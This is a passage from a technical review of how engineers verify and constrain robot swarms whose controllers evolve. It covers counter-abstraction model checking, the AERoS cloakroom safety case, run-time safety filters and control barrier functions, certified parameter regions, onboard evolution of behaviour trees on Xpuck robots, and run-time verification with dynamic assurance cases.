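A user may buy thirty robots, lose four and add ten, so a result for exactly three robots has limited value. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) developed a method that can cover every swarm size at once.

One verification method uses one template for a robot and one for its environment, and treats a swarm as any number of copies of the robot. To check a property of a single robot, it models that robot in full and replaces all the others with one abstract robot. The abstract robot records which states the others occupy, but not how many robots are in each. The same small model can therefore represent twenty robots or two thousand, and if the property holds in that model, it holds for a swarm of any size.

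If the property fails in the small model, the failure may not be real, because the abstraction can allow behaviour that no actual swarm would show. The program then looks for a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which adding more never changes the verdict. Once it finds one, it needs to check only the swarm sizes up to that number.

For the alpha algorithm on a five-by-five grid, the program took about nine minutes to establish a cutoff of three. The property fails with three robots, so it also fails in every larger swarm, and adding robots can't fix the problem. Checking each size separately could never have established this. Those checks took 15 seconds for three robots and more than three minutes for five, and they timed out at seven.

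The method has limits even for fixed controllers. Some swarms have no cutoff, so the search may never end, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio left out collision avoidance. They also assume that the robots behave identically, because one abstract robot can represent all the others only if they are copies of the same template. Embodied evolution breaks that assumption.

An engineer could try to make the method work by including the genome in the template. Every robot in the yard runs the same evolutionary loop, so if a robot's current genome counts as part of its state, all twenty robots are copies again. Suppose each of the four numbers in a robot's genome could only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. That gives 11⁴ = 14,641 genomes and raises a robot's 200 states to about 2.9 million, not counting any genomes stored in its memory. The check would probably still fail, because the model would have to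 allow robots to run genomes like robot 15's, which makes it turn away from every object.

### A safety case for a public cloakroom

The owner of a building needs more evidence than a proof about a grid to decide whether to let robots move around among the public. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) set out a process for assembling that evidence. They point out that existing safety standards for robots cover individual machines but not hazards that arise only when many interact.

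The process has six stages. Engineers define what the assurance has to cover, write safety requirements for the whole swarm, specify the data and test environments, design the behaviour, verify it, and then deploy it and test it again in realistic conditions. At each stage they link the evidence to specific claims in a structured argument called a safety case. If they find a problem, they go back to an earlier stage.

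The example is a swarm that stores and fetches jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 people. In a day without faults, the swarm must have fewer than one collision above 0.5 metres per second. Robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest, and fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. Other requirements cover breakdowns. For example, if half the robots have motor faults in half their wheels, the number standing still must rise by less than 10 per cent. These figures are targets, not measured results. The researchers had a safety engineer review the requirements and tried all but one in a simulator.

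AERoS allows engineers to evolve a swarm's behaviour at the design stage, provided they deploy the version they verified. A swarm that evolved in the field would have to return to the design stage with every new controller. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not cover learning by individual robots. They suggest engineers could add it by using AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning, from which they adapted AERoS. But AMLAS is for models that developers train offline, so it wouldn't cover a swarm that evolves during operation either. The researchers also say that autonomous systems need assurance that continues after deployment, which is a problem for any process that ends with a finished product.

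### Comparing models, simulators and real robots

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, carried out part of the cloakroom case at the University of Bristol. They reason that several imperfect methods give stronger evidence when they agree than any one of them gives alone.

Five robots had 200 seconds to find three carriers, the platforms that hold the jackets, and bring them to a delivery strip. They wandered at random around an arena 3.7 metres square, steering around obstacles. No robot was allowed into a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one at a time was allowed into an amber zone around it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one that modelled friction and collisions, and five with real robots. The real robots used the same code as the detailed simulator, and cameras tracked their positions.

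They also built a formal model of the whole swarm, which represents how likely robots are to be searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding something at each moment. They then used PRISM, a model checker that can calculate probabilities, to test the model against about 55 properties. The model's numbers came from the two simulators, so the real robots provide the independent confirmation, not the model's agreement with the simulators.

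All the methods showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule, and PRISM produced a counterexample in which a robot entered the red zone at step 11. The model also showed a problem that nobody had written into any controller. In the simple simulator, the robots spent more time avoiding things than working, and the researchers feared that they could get in each other's way indefinitely.

The methods agreed less well on how badly the swarm broke the rule. These are the average times per trial:

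| Situation | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Real robots crowded the amber zone for four times as long as simulated ones. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since the robots moved at random and there were only five real trials. Abeywickrama and colleagues say running enough physical trials to find out would cost too much.

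The fault was also easy to find. The robots wandered at random, and the tape that marked the zones had no effect on them, so nothing kept them away from the exit. A fault that appears once in a thousand trials would be a much harder test of the approach, because ten detailed simulations and five physical trials would probably miss it.

The researchers propose putting a Bluetooth beacon at the exit, changing the robots' design so that they avoid it, and repeating the comparison. This works because the controller is the same in the detailed simulator and on the robots, and doesn't change between trials. If the robots had been evolving their controllers, each of the five physical trials would have tested a different swarm. The gap between 46 and 73 seconds could then have come from the simulator's physics or from changes in the controllers, and the researchers wouldn't have known which to correct.

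### What a fixed controller leaves open

A swarm's emergent behaviour can change even when its controllers stay the same. The alpha algorithm kept two robots together, but lost one when the same program ran on three. Similarly, a yard owner who tests twenty robots and then buys ten more has an untested swarm of thirty.

Faults have a similar effect. A robot with a dead motor runs the tested software but moves differently, so the swarm's robots no longer behave identically even though their controllers do. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method allows for robots that stop altogether, but not for robots that keep running with a fault. The AERoS researchers recommend physical or simulated tests for motor faults because a faulty wheel is hard to describe in a formal model. Their requirements also assume a dry, smooth floor with no more than four boxes and robots per square metre, which excludes a crowded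 event where someone spills a drink.

These cases also support the argument that fixed controllers are brittle. Offline designers can simulate faults and varied sites in advance, but this prepares the swarm only for changes they think of.

For a yard or a cloakroom, that may be good enough. An engineer can list the conditions to test, including the number of robots, the number of broken motors and the state of the floor, and try several values of each. An operator can then notice when one of them goes out of range. Testers of an evolving swarm would have to cover the same conditions in combination with controllers that they can't list. The advantage of fixed controllers is smaller on the seabed, because the engineer doesn't know which conditions to list. Even Birattari and colleagues, who wrote their paper as a manifesto for offline design, expect online methods and mixtures of the two to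 have a role.

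## The case for letting controllers change within limits set beforehand

Another approach divides each robot's software into a part that evolves and a fixed part that limits what the evolving part can do. Engineers verify the limits instead of the controllers. If the yard's robots activate 120 new controllers in an hour, engineers don't have to test all 120, because the verified part has not changed.

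Setting limits beforehand works only if hazards are easier to describe than good behaviour. The yard's owner may not know how twenty robots should search for objects, but knows they must not hit anyone. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) similarly argues that engineers can often list forbidden actions even when they don't know exactly how the environment will respond.

Engineers can set such limits by checking each command before it reaches the motors, by letting the swarm choose only among controllers they have already tested, or by proving that a whole range of parameter values is safe.

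### Checking every command before it reaches the motors

A run-time safety filter is a fixed component between a robot's controller and its motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the simplex architecture, in which a monitor detects when a limit is about to be violated and a switch then transfers control from the main controller to a backup that keeps the system safe. Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, works this way, and its backup is a fixed roll and pull-up. In the yard, the evolving neural network would be the main controller, and the backup could simply brake.

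Engineers disagree about how much of this they need to verify. Some verify only the backup, the monitor and the switch. Others don't require a proof for the backup, because good backups can be as hard to verify as the main controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In its case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

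In a swarm, each robot needs its own monitor, backup and switch, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a design. At every control step, the monitor checks whether the robot and its neighbours could, in the worst case, reach a position before the next step from which the backup can't recover. If they could, the backup takes over. The main controller gets control back only when there is a larger margin, which prevents rapid switching.

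A switch replaces the controller's command completely. Control barrier functions make smaller corrections. For two robots at distance d that must stay at least D apart, an engineer can define

h = d² − D²

This number, h, is positive when the robots are far enough apart, zero at the limit and negative when they are too close. The filter requires that h never falls faster than γh per second, where γ (gamma) is a positive number the engineer chooses. As the robots approach the limit, h shrinks, and the rate at which it may fall shrinks with it, reaching zero at the limit.

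If the robots approach each other at speed v, then d² falls at a rate of 2dv, so the condition becomes

2dv ≤ γ(d² − D²), or v ≤ γ(d² − D²) / 2d

Suppose two drones must stay at least D = 10 metres apart, γ is 0.5 per second, and their controllers command a closing speed of 3 metres per second.

| Distance | h | Highest closing speed allowed | Effect on the demand for 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 300 | 3.75 m/s | Passes unchanged |
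| 15 m | 125 | 2.08 m/s | Filter cuts it to 2.08 m/s |
| 12 m | 44 | 0.92 m/s | Filter cuts it to 0.92 m/s |
| 10 m | 0 | 0 | Drones come no closer |

The filter starts to intervene at about 17.7 metres. Drones that started 20 metres apart and always approached as fast as the condition allows would be 10.1 metres apart after ten seconds and would never get closer than 10 metres. The calculation uses only the distance and the commanded speeds, not the controllers' parameters, so the limit still holds after a controller is replaced.

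*Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* (Borrmann, Wang and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea to swarms. It sets one condition for each pair of robots, and the filter searches for commands that satisfy every condition while differing as little as possible from the controllers' commands. If no collision is imminent, the controllers' commands pass unchanged.

The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses such a filter to protect its robots from other people's software. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes how outside researchers upload programs to control up to twenty small wheeled robots. The designers had to guarantee that no program would damage the robots, even if its author was careless or malicious. Someone deploying an evolving swarm has a similar problem, because nobody has reviewed the new controllers. Two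 visiting programs treated robots as points with no size and had no collision avoidance, but ran successfully with the filter in place.

The Robotarium also simulates each program fifty times before running it. If the simulated collisions do little enough damage, the user may turn the filter off. Turning it off wouldn't be safe for an evolving swarm, because the simulations would cover only the controllers tested in them.

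A filter has to be fast enough to check every command. The Robotarium's central version took 5.6 milliseconds per update for ten robots but 78 milliseconds for a hundred, too slow for the thirty updates a second the designers wanted. When each robot considered only its neighbours, the calculation took an estimated 5.4 milliseconds per robot with a hundred robots. Pickem and colleagues made this estimate by running that version on one computer and dividing the total time by the number of robots.

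The formula above assumes that robots can change speed instantly. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, accounted for braking by requiring the closing speed to stay below √(2a(d − D)), where a is the two robots' combined maximum deceleration. If each drone can slow by only 0.1 metres per second every second, the limit at 12 metres is 0.89 metres per second, slightly below the 0.92 that the simpler formula allows. They tested the filter on wheeled robots whose controllers they had designed to cause collisions. All the robots avoided each other and reached their goals.

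A suitable h is hard to find for more complicated robots, so engineers may train a neural network to approximate it. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), such a network provides no guarantee until someone verifies it, and one common verification method gives a guarantee only for a limited set of situations. Engineers can also write a protective layer by hand without a proof, as researchers did for the evolving Xpuck swarm described in the next section.

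The filter, whatever its form, has to stay outside the genome. If γ or D evolved, a mutation that relaxed the limit could let a robot collect faster, and that mutation would spread.

The filter can also change which controllers evolve. Suppose robot 12's new controller drives straight at people, and the filter stops the robot every time. The controller may still score well, and other robots may copy it. Anisimov and colleagues warn that filters may hide the loss of safe behaviour rather than prevent it. After a week, the yard could contain twenty controllers that are safe only while their filters work.

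### Choosing among controllers tested in advance

A swarm can adapt using only tested controllers if engineers give it a large collection to choose from. Bossens and Tarapore (2020) tried this in *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation* with six simulated robots that had to carry food to a nest.

Bossens and Tarapore first built the collection offline, with an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. It divides the swarm's possible behaviours into bins and keeps the best controller in each bin, so the collection doesn't fill up with controllers that behave alike. They evaluated 500 new controllers in each of 20,000 generations, ten million in total, and kept about 500. The best collected just over five food items per robot, and the average was just under two. The weaker ones were worth storing because a controller that does poorly on intact robots may do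 better than the others on damaged ones.

The researchers then damaged the swarm. In one set of tests, each robot had a one-in-four chance of keeping both wheels working, and otherwise its left wheel, its right wheel or both ran at half speed. The swarm had thirty trials, an hour in total, to find a better controller in the collection, and it could do this without identifying the faults.

Thirty trials cover only a small part of the collection, so the search algorithm uses each result to update the expected scores of similar controllers. In a simplified example with invented numbers, controllers A, B and C scored 5, 4.5 and 3 in simulation. The damaged swarm tries A and scores 1, which is 4 below expectation. B behaves much like A (similarity 0.9), so the algorithm lowers its expected score by 0.9 × 4, from 4.5 to 0.9. C behaves quite differently (similarity 0.1), so its expected score drops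 only from 3 to 2.6, and the swarm tries C next. The real algorithm also adds a bonus for controllers whose scores are uncertain, so that it doesn't rule them out too soon.

These are the average scores after an hour, when all the robots ran the same controller:

| What went wrong | Bossens and Tarapore's search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Front distance sensors | 3.01 | 2.48 |
| Floor sensors | 1.93 | 1.74 |
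| Wheels | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| One robot wandering at the edge of the nest | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| One robot stuck on a food source | 2.85 | 2.45 |
| Only one food source left | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The differences for the wheels and for the single food source were small enough to be due to chance. Bossens and Tarapore report improvements of up to 80 per cent over the swarm's performance just after the damage. But the best controller had scored just over five on an intact swarm, so the recovery was far from complete.

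A collection of 500 controllers is small enough to test. Engineers could run each one on a whole swarm and discard any that makes robots hit people or block a fire exit. They would have to add these tests, because Bossens and Tarapore selected controllers only for performance. The tests would use intact robots, but the swarm would be searching the collection because something had changed. A controller that steers robots around people when their sensors work may drive them into people when a sensor is stuck. Tests with simulated faults would catch this only if they included a stuck sensor.

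Bossens and Tarapore also tried letting each robot choose its own controller and share its results with robots that had the same fault. This found controllers that performed better than having the whole swarm use any single controller from the collection. But performance fell when the researchers combined the best controllers found for each robot into one swarm, because each robot had judged controllers by its own results and ignored the effect on the others. Testing every combination beforehand would also be impractical, because six robots choosing among 500 controllers have up to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ combinations. To stay testable, the swarm has to switch controllers together, which requires a coordinator or some way for the robots to agree.

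### Proving a range of parameters safe

Engineers can allow more new controllers by proving that every setting of a network's parameters within a certain region is safe. The robots can then try any values inside the region without a new proof.

Suppose robot 7 also has a sensor for people on its left. Two extra numbers in its genome set how much a person there speeds up the left and right wheels. The robot turns right, away from the person, if the left wheel turns faster, so the first number must be larger than the second. They start at 0.8 and 0.2. If each must stay within 0.25 of its starting value, the first is never below 0.55 and the second never above 0.45, so the robot always turns away. If a mutation lowers the first number to 0.5, the software raises it to 0.55 before the robot activates the genome.

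*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such regions for neural networks. The method gives each parameter an interval and calculates the lowest and highest values that every part of the network could produce. If even the worst output meets the requirement, the whole region is safe. Optimisation then makes the intervals as wide as it can. The guarantee holds however an update came about, because the software moves any parameter outside its interval back to the edge. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines allow planned updates to a model only if developers can show beforehand that they are safe.

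This should suit evolution, although the experiments used other learning methods. If every robot in the yard starts with the same certified controller and the same intervals, crossover takes each number from one of two parents inside the region, so the new controller is inside it too and only mutations need correcting.

Anisimov and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated agent that crosses a frozen lake, drawn as a four-by-four grid, without falling into a hole. The agent learned one layout and then had to learn another with the holes in different places. They wanted it to learn the new layout without becoming unsafe on the old one. For every square next to a hole, they listed the safe moves, and then calculated a region in which the network always chose one of them. These are the averages over ten repetitions:

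| How the agent learned the new layout | Safe crossings of the old layout | Successful crossings of the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Without restrictions | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty for changing important parameters | 60% | 100% |
| Inside the certified region | 100% | 100% |

Staying within the region did not hurt the agent's performance here, but on an eight-by-eight grid the agent did slightly worse on the new layout than agents that learned without the region. The proof does not guarantee that the region contains a controller that can do the task. It also covers safety only on the old layout, so such a proof would not protect a swarm from new hazards in an unfamiliar place.

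A proof also covers only the situations in its specification. With an object as well as a person on its left, robot 7 might add 0.2 to its left wheel and 0.3 to its right because of the object. In the worst case, both wheels then get 0.75 and the robot drives straight on. Anisimov and colleagues avoid such gaps by checking every square where a wrong move is possible, which is feasible because the grid is finite and the agent has only four moves. The yard's robots, however, have continuous sensor readings and wheel speeds. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can handle continuous inputs, but their guarantee concerns average performance, which they estimate from a sample. With 1,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is about five percentage points. That may be acceptable for a program that sorts images, but a guarantee about averages can't ensure that a robot never hits a person.

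The calculation overestimates how far the outputs could move, and it becomes less precise with each layer of the network. To keep the proof valid, the intervals for the early layers have to be very narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that in deep networks those layers may hardly be able to change. The intervals also apply to only one network layout, so a method like odNEAT, which adds neurons, would leave the certified region as soon as it added one. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* lists the lack of theoretical guarantees of safety and stability as a major obstacle for robots that redesign their own models.

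### What limits on single robots leave out

All three mechanisms mostly limit one robot or one pair at a time, but the yard's owner also cares about what the whole swarm does.

Suppose a filter keeps the robots at least two metres from people and from each other. Six robots can stand in a ring around a person, each exactly two metres from the person and from the robots on either side. Twelve more can form a ring behind them, so that eighteen robots surround the person without breaking either limit. This could happen without anyone intending it if the objects the robots are looking for are near the bench where the person is sitting.

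A minimum distance does not keep a swarm together, since robots that drive apart forever satisfy it. In the alpha algorithm's counterexample, robot 3 follows the others at a constant distance without regaining contact, and never comes too close to any of them. Engineers have to write a separate limit for cohesion, such as h = R² − d² for two robots a distance d apart that must stay within radio range R. In *Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots* (2016), Wang, Ames and Egerstedt propose a way to combine such goals. Someone still has to decide which pairs must stay in contact. Requiring it of all 190 pairs in the yard means that no two robots can ever be further apart than radio range, while requiring it only of enough pairs to form a chain means that one broken robot can split the swarm.

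Coverage is harder to enforce. If the swarm has to inspect every part of the yard each day, a filter can block a robot's move but can't send it to a neglected corner. Twenty parked robots would satisfy every limit on speed and distance without inspecting anything. A filter is suited to preventing unwanted events, so coverage depends on the evolving controllers.

Some rules about the whole swarm reduce to rules about pairs. For example, the cloakroom's rule that only one robot at a time may enter the amber zone means that no two robots may be there together. But the rule that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still requires a count of the whole swarm, which no robot can see. The proof by Mehmood and colleagues for the distributed simplex design covers limits on single robots and on neighbouring pairs, so it would not cover the rule about standing still.

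In *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026) instead set limits on the swarm's distribution, meaning the share of the robots in each part of the area. In the yard, a limit could be that no more than a quarter of the swarm may be near the gate. They then derive rules for individual robots from these limits, and identify conditions under which a robot can follow the rules using only information from others within communication range. They tested the method in simulation. The individual rules match the limits on the swarm when the number of robots is very large, so the match may be looser for twenty robots.

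### When filters conflict or sensors fail

A robot near several others has to satisfy several conditions at once, and there may be no command that satisfies them all. Suppose the person in the middle of the two rings steps toward one of the robots. That robot has to back away, but another robot is exactly two metres behind it, so it will break a limit unless the robots behind it also move.

Wang and colleagues note that as a swarm grows, there may be no allowed commands left. Their solution is emergency braking, which they prove always avoids collisions between robots that follow their rules. The proof doesn't cover a person who keeps walking. Braking also doesn't suit fixed-wing drones, which have to keep moving to stay in the air.

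Robots can get stuck even when they obey every limit. If two meet head-on in a passage, each filter stops its robot from advancing, and they may stay there indefinitely. Wang and colleagues added a routine that detects such deadlocks and consistently pushes the robots to one side, like a traffic rule. They also observe that conventional collision avoidance takes up most of the robots' time in dense groups, as in the cloakroom simulation. A filter that intervenes as little as possible reduces this problem, but robots in a crowded space still have few safe commands to choose from.

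The guarantees also require every robot's filter to work. When each robot filters its own commands, it has no information about its neighbour's next move, so Mehmood and colleagues divide the responsibility for keeping apart equally. The two drones at 12 metres could each contribute 0.46 metres per second to the permitted closing speed of 0.92. If one drone's filter crashed and the drone approached at 3 metres per second, it would pass the 10-metre limit in less than a second. The other drone's filter wouldn't make it retreat until they were already too close.

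A working filter can still receive wrong data. Mehmood and colleagues assume that each robot in their flock can accurately sense its neighbours' positions and velocities. If the drones' sensors add two metres to every distance, they read 14 metres when the drones are 12 metres apart, and the filter allows 1.71 metres per second instead of 0.92. It stops them only when they are 8 metres apart. Engineers can increase D to cover the largest error they expect, but the swarm then needs more space, and a broken sensor can be wrong by any amount.

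The Robotarium avoided most of this difficulty because a camera above the arena tracked every robot. The robots had no distance sensors of their own. A swarm in the field has no such camera, and its filter and evolving controller will often use the same sensors, so one fault disables both. A neighbour's brakes may also be weaker than the filter assumes. In *Safety barrier certificates for heterogeneous multi-robot systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt have each robot estimate its neighbours' dynamics when these are unknown.

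### How much adaptation the limits prevent

Filters allow any genome but block some of the behaviour it would produce. If the yard's robots must stay two metres apart, two of them can never push a heavy object together, so the swarm can't learn to clear the heavy objects the owner wants gone. An engineer could allow robots to come closer while pushing, but has to think of this exception before deployment.

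A minimum distance between robots could stop evolution. If they can communicate only within one metre and the filter keeps them two metres apart, they never exchange genomes, and a swarm running mEDEA would come to a halt.

Dividing responsibility for safety between robots also restricts them more than necessary. A drone 12 metres from a parked one could safely approach it at 0.92 metres per second, but its own filter would allow only 0.46.

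Certified regions exclude some safe controllers. Robot 7 would still turn away from a person if its two extra numbers were 0.4 and 0.1, but the interval for the first number starts at 0.55. Wider intervals aren't always better, because the extra room may go to parameters that hardly matter. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the regions most useful for learning the next task appeared early in their optimisation, before the regions reached their largest size. They suggest using a small amount of data from likely future tasks to decide which parameters need room, but this requires engineers to know something about the site beforehand. If the swarm has to meet several requirements, its parameters must stay in the region for each one, and adding requirements can shrink the overlap between these regions but never enlarge it.

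A swarm limited to a stored collection cannot create new controllers, so if none of the 500 suits the seabed, it can only pick the least bad one. Bossens and Tarapore suggest storing controllers that can change during operation, which would give the swarm more room to adapt but bring back the problem of untested behaviour.

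## The case for checking each new controller during operation

Some researchers would let a swarm evolve new controllers in the field and check them there, rather than limit it to controllers tested in advance. The robots then need a way to check a controller on board, and something safe to do if the controller fails the check.

### Simulating the swarm on its own robots

Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019), in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, considered embodied evolution too slow, because it can take hours or days, and too risky for the robots. They built a hybrid in which nine robots, called Xpucks, evolved controllers in simulation on their onboard computers while they worked, and drove with the best ones. Each Xpuck is a two-wheeled robot 7.5 centimetres across, with a top speed of 13 centimetres per second and a graphics processor that can simulate the whole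 swarm hundreds of times in parallel.

The swarm had to push a blue frisbee toward one end of a walled arena measuring 2 metres by 1.5 metres. Whenever the frisbee touched either end wall, the experimenters paused the robots, put it back near the centre and restarted the robots where they stood. The score was

distance the frisbee moved toward the target end / (time × a robot's top speed)

A score of 1 would mean the frisbee moved at a robot's top speed throughout, and a negative score means it went the wrong way.

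Each controller was a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions that the robot runs through ten times a second. Each leaf either checks a condition, such as whether the camera sees blue straight ahead, or sets the robot's movement. The branching points determine which leaves are used. A "sequence" works through its branches until one fails, and a "selection" works through its branches until one succeeds. Any branch is itself a valid tree, so evolution can swap branches between trees without breaking them.

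Each robot ran the following procedure:

1. It created 256 random trees and simulated the swarm for one minute with each tree.
2. It kept the best 64 and replaced about a quarter of the others with new random trees or with combinations of good ones, usually without mutation.
3. It broadcast its best tree, and replaced its eight worst trees with the best eight it had received from other robots.
4. It simulated the resulting trees and repeated the cycle, which took about 11 seconds.
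5. Every two minutes it loaded its best tree and drove with it, while evolution continued in the background.

This is called an island model because each robot's trees evolve mostly on their own and only a few migrate. Surviving trees are simulated again in the next cycle, so a lucky first score matters less. An Xpuck's controller has its first trial in a simulated arena, whereas robot 7's new controller in the generic loop is first tried in the yard.

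### How the evolved controllers did in the arena

*Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms* (Jones, 2020) reports 29 runs, nine of which the researchers discarded because of flat batteries or slow Wi-Fi. Each run lasted 16 minutes, and each robot drove with seven controllers in that time. In the remaining 20 runs, the real swarm's average score rose from 0.004 in the first two minutes of driving to 0.085 (about one centimetre per second) in the last two.

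The runs differed widely. In the last two minutes, eleven swarms scored above 0.1, and the best scored 0.24, so some swarms had good controllers within 15 minutes. Four swarms pushed the frisbee the wrong way, one of them scoring −0.197. Scores also varied within a run. One swarm scored 0.17 in its second two-minute period, 0.02 in its sixth and 0.17 again in its seventh.

The simulations had predicted an average final score of 0.21. Jones and colleagues compared each run's real score with new simulations of the same mixture of controllers, and in 18 of the 20 runs the difference could have been due to chance. But each mixture had only one real trial, so the test could detect only large errors. In one run the simulations gave 0.077 and the real swarm scored −0.082, and even that difference could have been due to chance according to the test.

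The new simulations averaged 0.14, so more than half of the drop from 0.21 to 0.085 did not come from the move to real robots. A likely reason is that evolution picks the highest of many noisy scores, which tend to be partly luck. A swarm that uses simulation as a check should therefore run fresh simulations of the chosen controller instead of relying on the scores used to select it.

The robots did their own computing, but a motion-capture system sent each one its compass heading and its neighbours' positions over Wi-Fi. According to Jones, a separate computer also passed the trees from robot to robot. The statement in the University of Bristol's *Inspired from nature* (2019) that the swarm had "no reliance on external infrastructure" is therefore true only of the computing. Jones and colleagues say that extra hardware on the robots could supply the headings and positions instead.

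### How they narrowed the reality gap

Checking a controller in simulation is only useful if the simulator resembles the arena. Jones and colleagues recorded one or two real robots pushing the frisbee, recreated the pushes in the simulator, and adjusted its friction and collision settings until the simulated and real paths matched as closely as possible. They also measured the delays in the robots' sensors and gave the simulated sensors the same delays.

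Next, they measured how much a real robot's movements vary when it repeats a command, and added ten times that much random variation to the simulator. With this variation, a controller that works only when the wheels respond exactly as commanded scores badly, even if the simulator gets some details wrong.

The simulator did not model collisions well, because its robots were perfect circles and real robots have rough edges that catch. Every robot therefore had a fixed behaviour that took priority over the evolved tree and turned the robot away from obstacles. The sensors for this behaviour sat above the top of the frisbee, so the robots avoided walls and each other but could still push the frisbee. The fixed behaviour limits what an evolved tree can do, as a run-time safety filter does, but nobody proved that it prevents collisions.

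In an earlier test of these measures, Jones evolved one controller in simulation and ran it 19 times on the real robots. He found no difference between its simulated and real performance. This result is stronger evidence than the single trials in the later experiment.

### Reading and improving an evolved controller

Jones and colleagues used behaviour trees because people can read them, whereas a neural network is a list of numbers. Evolved trees are still hard to read at first because they accumulate branches that do nothing. In the run with the best simulated score, seven of the nine robots ended with trees that behaved identically, and the researchers analysed one with 134 nodes.

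The researchers wrote a program that removes parts of a tree without changing its behaviour. For example, if one branch of a sequence always fails, the robot never reaches the branches after it, so the program deletes them. This left 20 nodes, which Jones reduced to nine by hand. To catch mistakes, they simulated nine robots for a minute with the original tree and again with the reduced one, and compared the complete records of positions, sensor readings and motor commands.

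The nine nodes are fairly easy to explain. The robot first avoids obstacles. If the frisbee is not straight ahead, the robot circles anticlockwise until it sees blue, then turns toward the blue. If the frisbee is straight ahead and the robot faces the target end, it drives forward and pushes the frisbee. If the robot faces the other end, it stops to avoid pushing the frisbee backwards.

A robot drifts to one side as it pushes, so a single robot often pushed the frisbee in a circle. Two robots corrected each other's drift and pushed it steadily. The tree contains nothing about a second robot at the frisbee, and the researchers discovered the cooperation by simulating two robots together. Someone who reads a controller can learn what one robot will do in a given situation but may still miss the swarm's emergent behaviour.

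The researchers then adjusted four numbers in the tree so that a single robot could push better. In 1,000 simulations before and after the change, the swarm's average score rose from 0.27 to 0.30. They did not report testing the improved tree on real robots.

Winfield said in the university's announcement that people can understand how this system makes decisions, which is almost impossible with many systems based on deep learning. Understanding it can still be hard, as with the 235-node tree that the other two robots in the same swarm ran. That tree relied on a quirk in the software that executes the trees. A tree is supposed to set the robot's movement only once per update, and the software marks an unset movement with the special value "not a number". This tree did arithmetic with that value, which gave "not a number" again, so the software let it set the movement a second time. An inspector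 who knew only the official rules would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### Verification while the system runs

Run-time verification means checking a system against a specification during operation. In its simplest form, a monitor watches for a forbidden event. Quantitative verification at run time also calculates whether the system is likely to meet its requirements from now on. *Self-adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) argues that critical software should keep verifying its own adaptation decisions as its environment changes. Its framework uses PRISM, the probabilistic model checker from the cloakroom study. *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gerasimou, 2016) describes how software can use such calculations to decide how to adapt, based on what it observes during operation.

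*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an underwater vehicle that measures the ocean. For every 10 metres it travels, the vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. It can change its speed and switch sensors on or off. If several settings meet both requirements, it picks the one with the lowest combined score for energy use and slowness.

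Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second when sensor A slows from five measurements a second to two. The software puts the new rate into its model and recalculates. The quantity to minimise is the energy in joules plus 100 divided by the speed.

| Setting | Accurate measurements per 10 m | Energy per 10 m | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A at 2 m/s | 9 | 30 J | Not allowed: too few measurements |
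| Sensor A at 0.8 m/s | 24 | 75 J | 200 |
| Sensors A and B at 2 m/s | 26 | 110 J | 160 |

The software switches on sensor B and keeps the vehicle at the same speed. If it finds no suitable setting within two seconds, the vehicle must stop and wait until the software finds one or an operator sends new instructions. A vehicle that travels at most 2 metres per second therefore covers no more than 4 metres without proper measurements.

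This works because engineers have worked out how speed and sensors affect the results, so the software only has to update the numbers. But when evolution gives robot 7 a new neural network, nobody has a model of what it does. Robot 7 could build one by simulating the network many times, much as the cloakroom model's numbers came from simulators, but errors in the simulator would carry over into the model. A full model of the swarm would also have the same explosion in the number of states that limits model checking of fixed swarms.

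### Assurance cases that change with the system

The safety case for the cloakroom swarm linked evidence to claims about one finished design. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues propose ENTRUST, a method for systems that change after deployment. They use the broader term "assurance case" because the argument can cover requirements other than safety.

Before deployment, engineers verify the software that will make the changes and write as much of the argument as they can, leaving placeholders for evidence that doesn't exist yet. During operation, each time the system selects new settings, it verifies them and fills in the placeholders automatically. In the underwater example, one placeholder would be for evidence that the current settings stay within 120 joules, and the system would fill it with the calculation that gives 110 joules.

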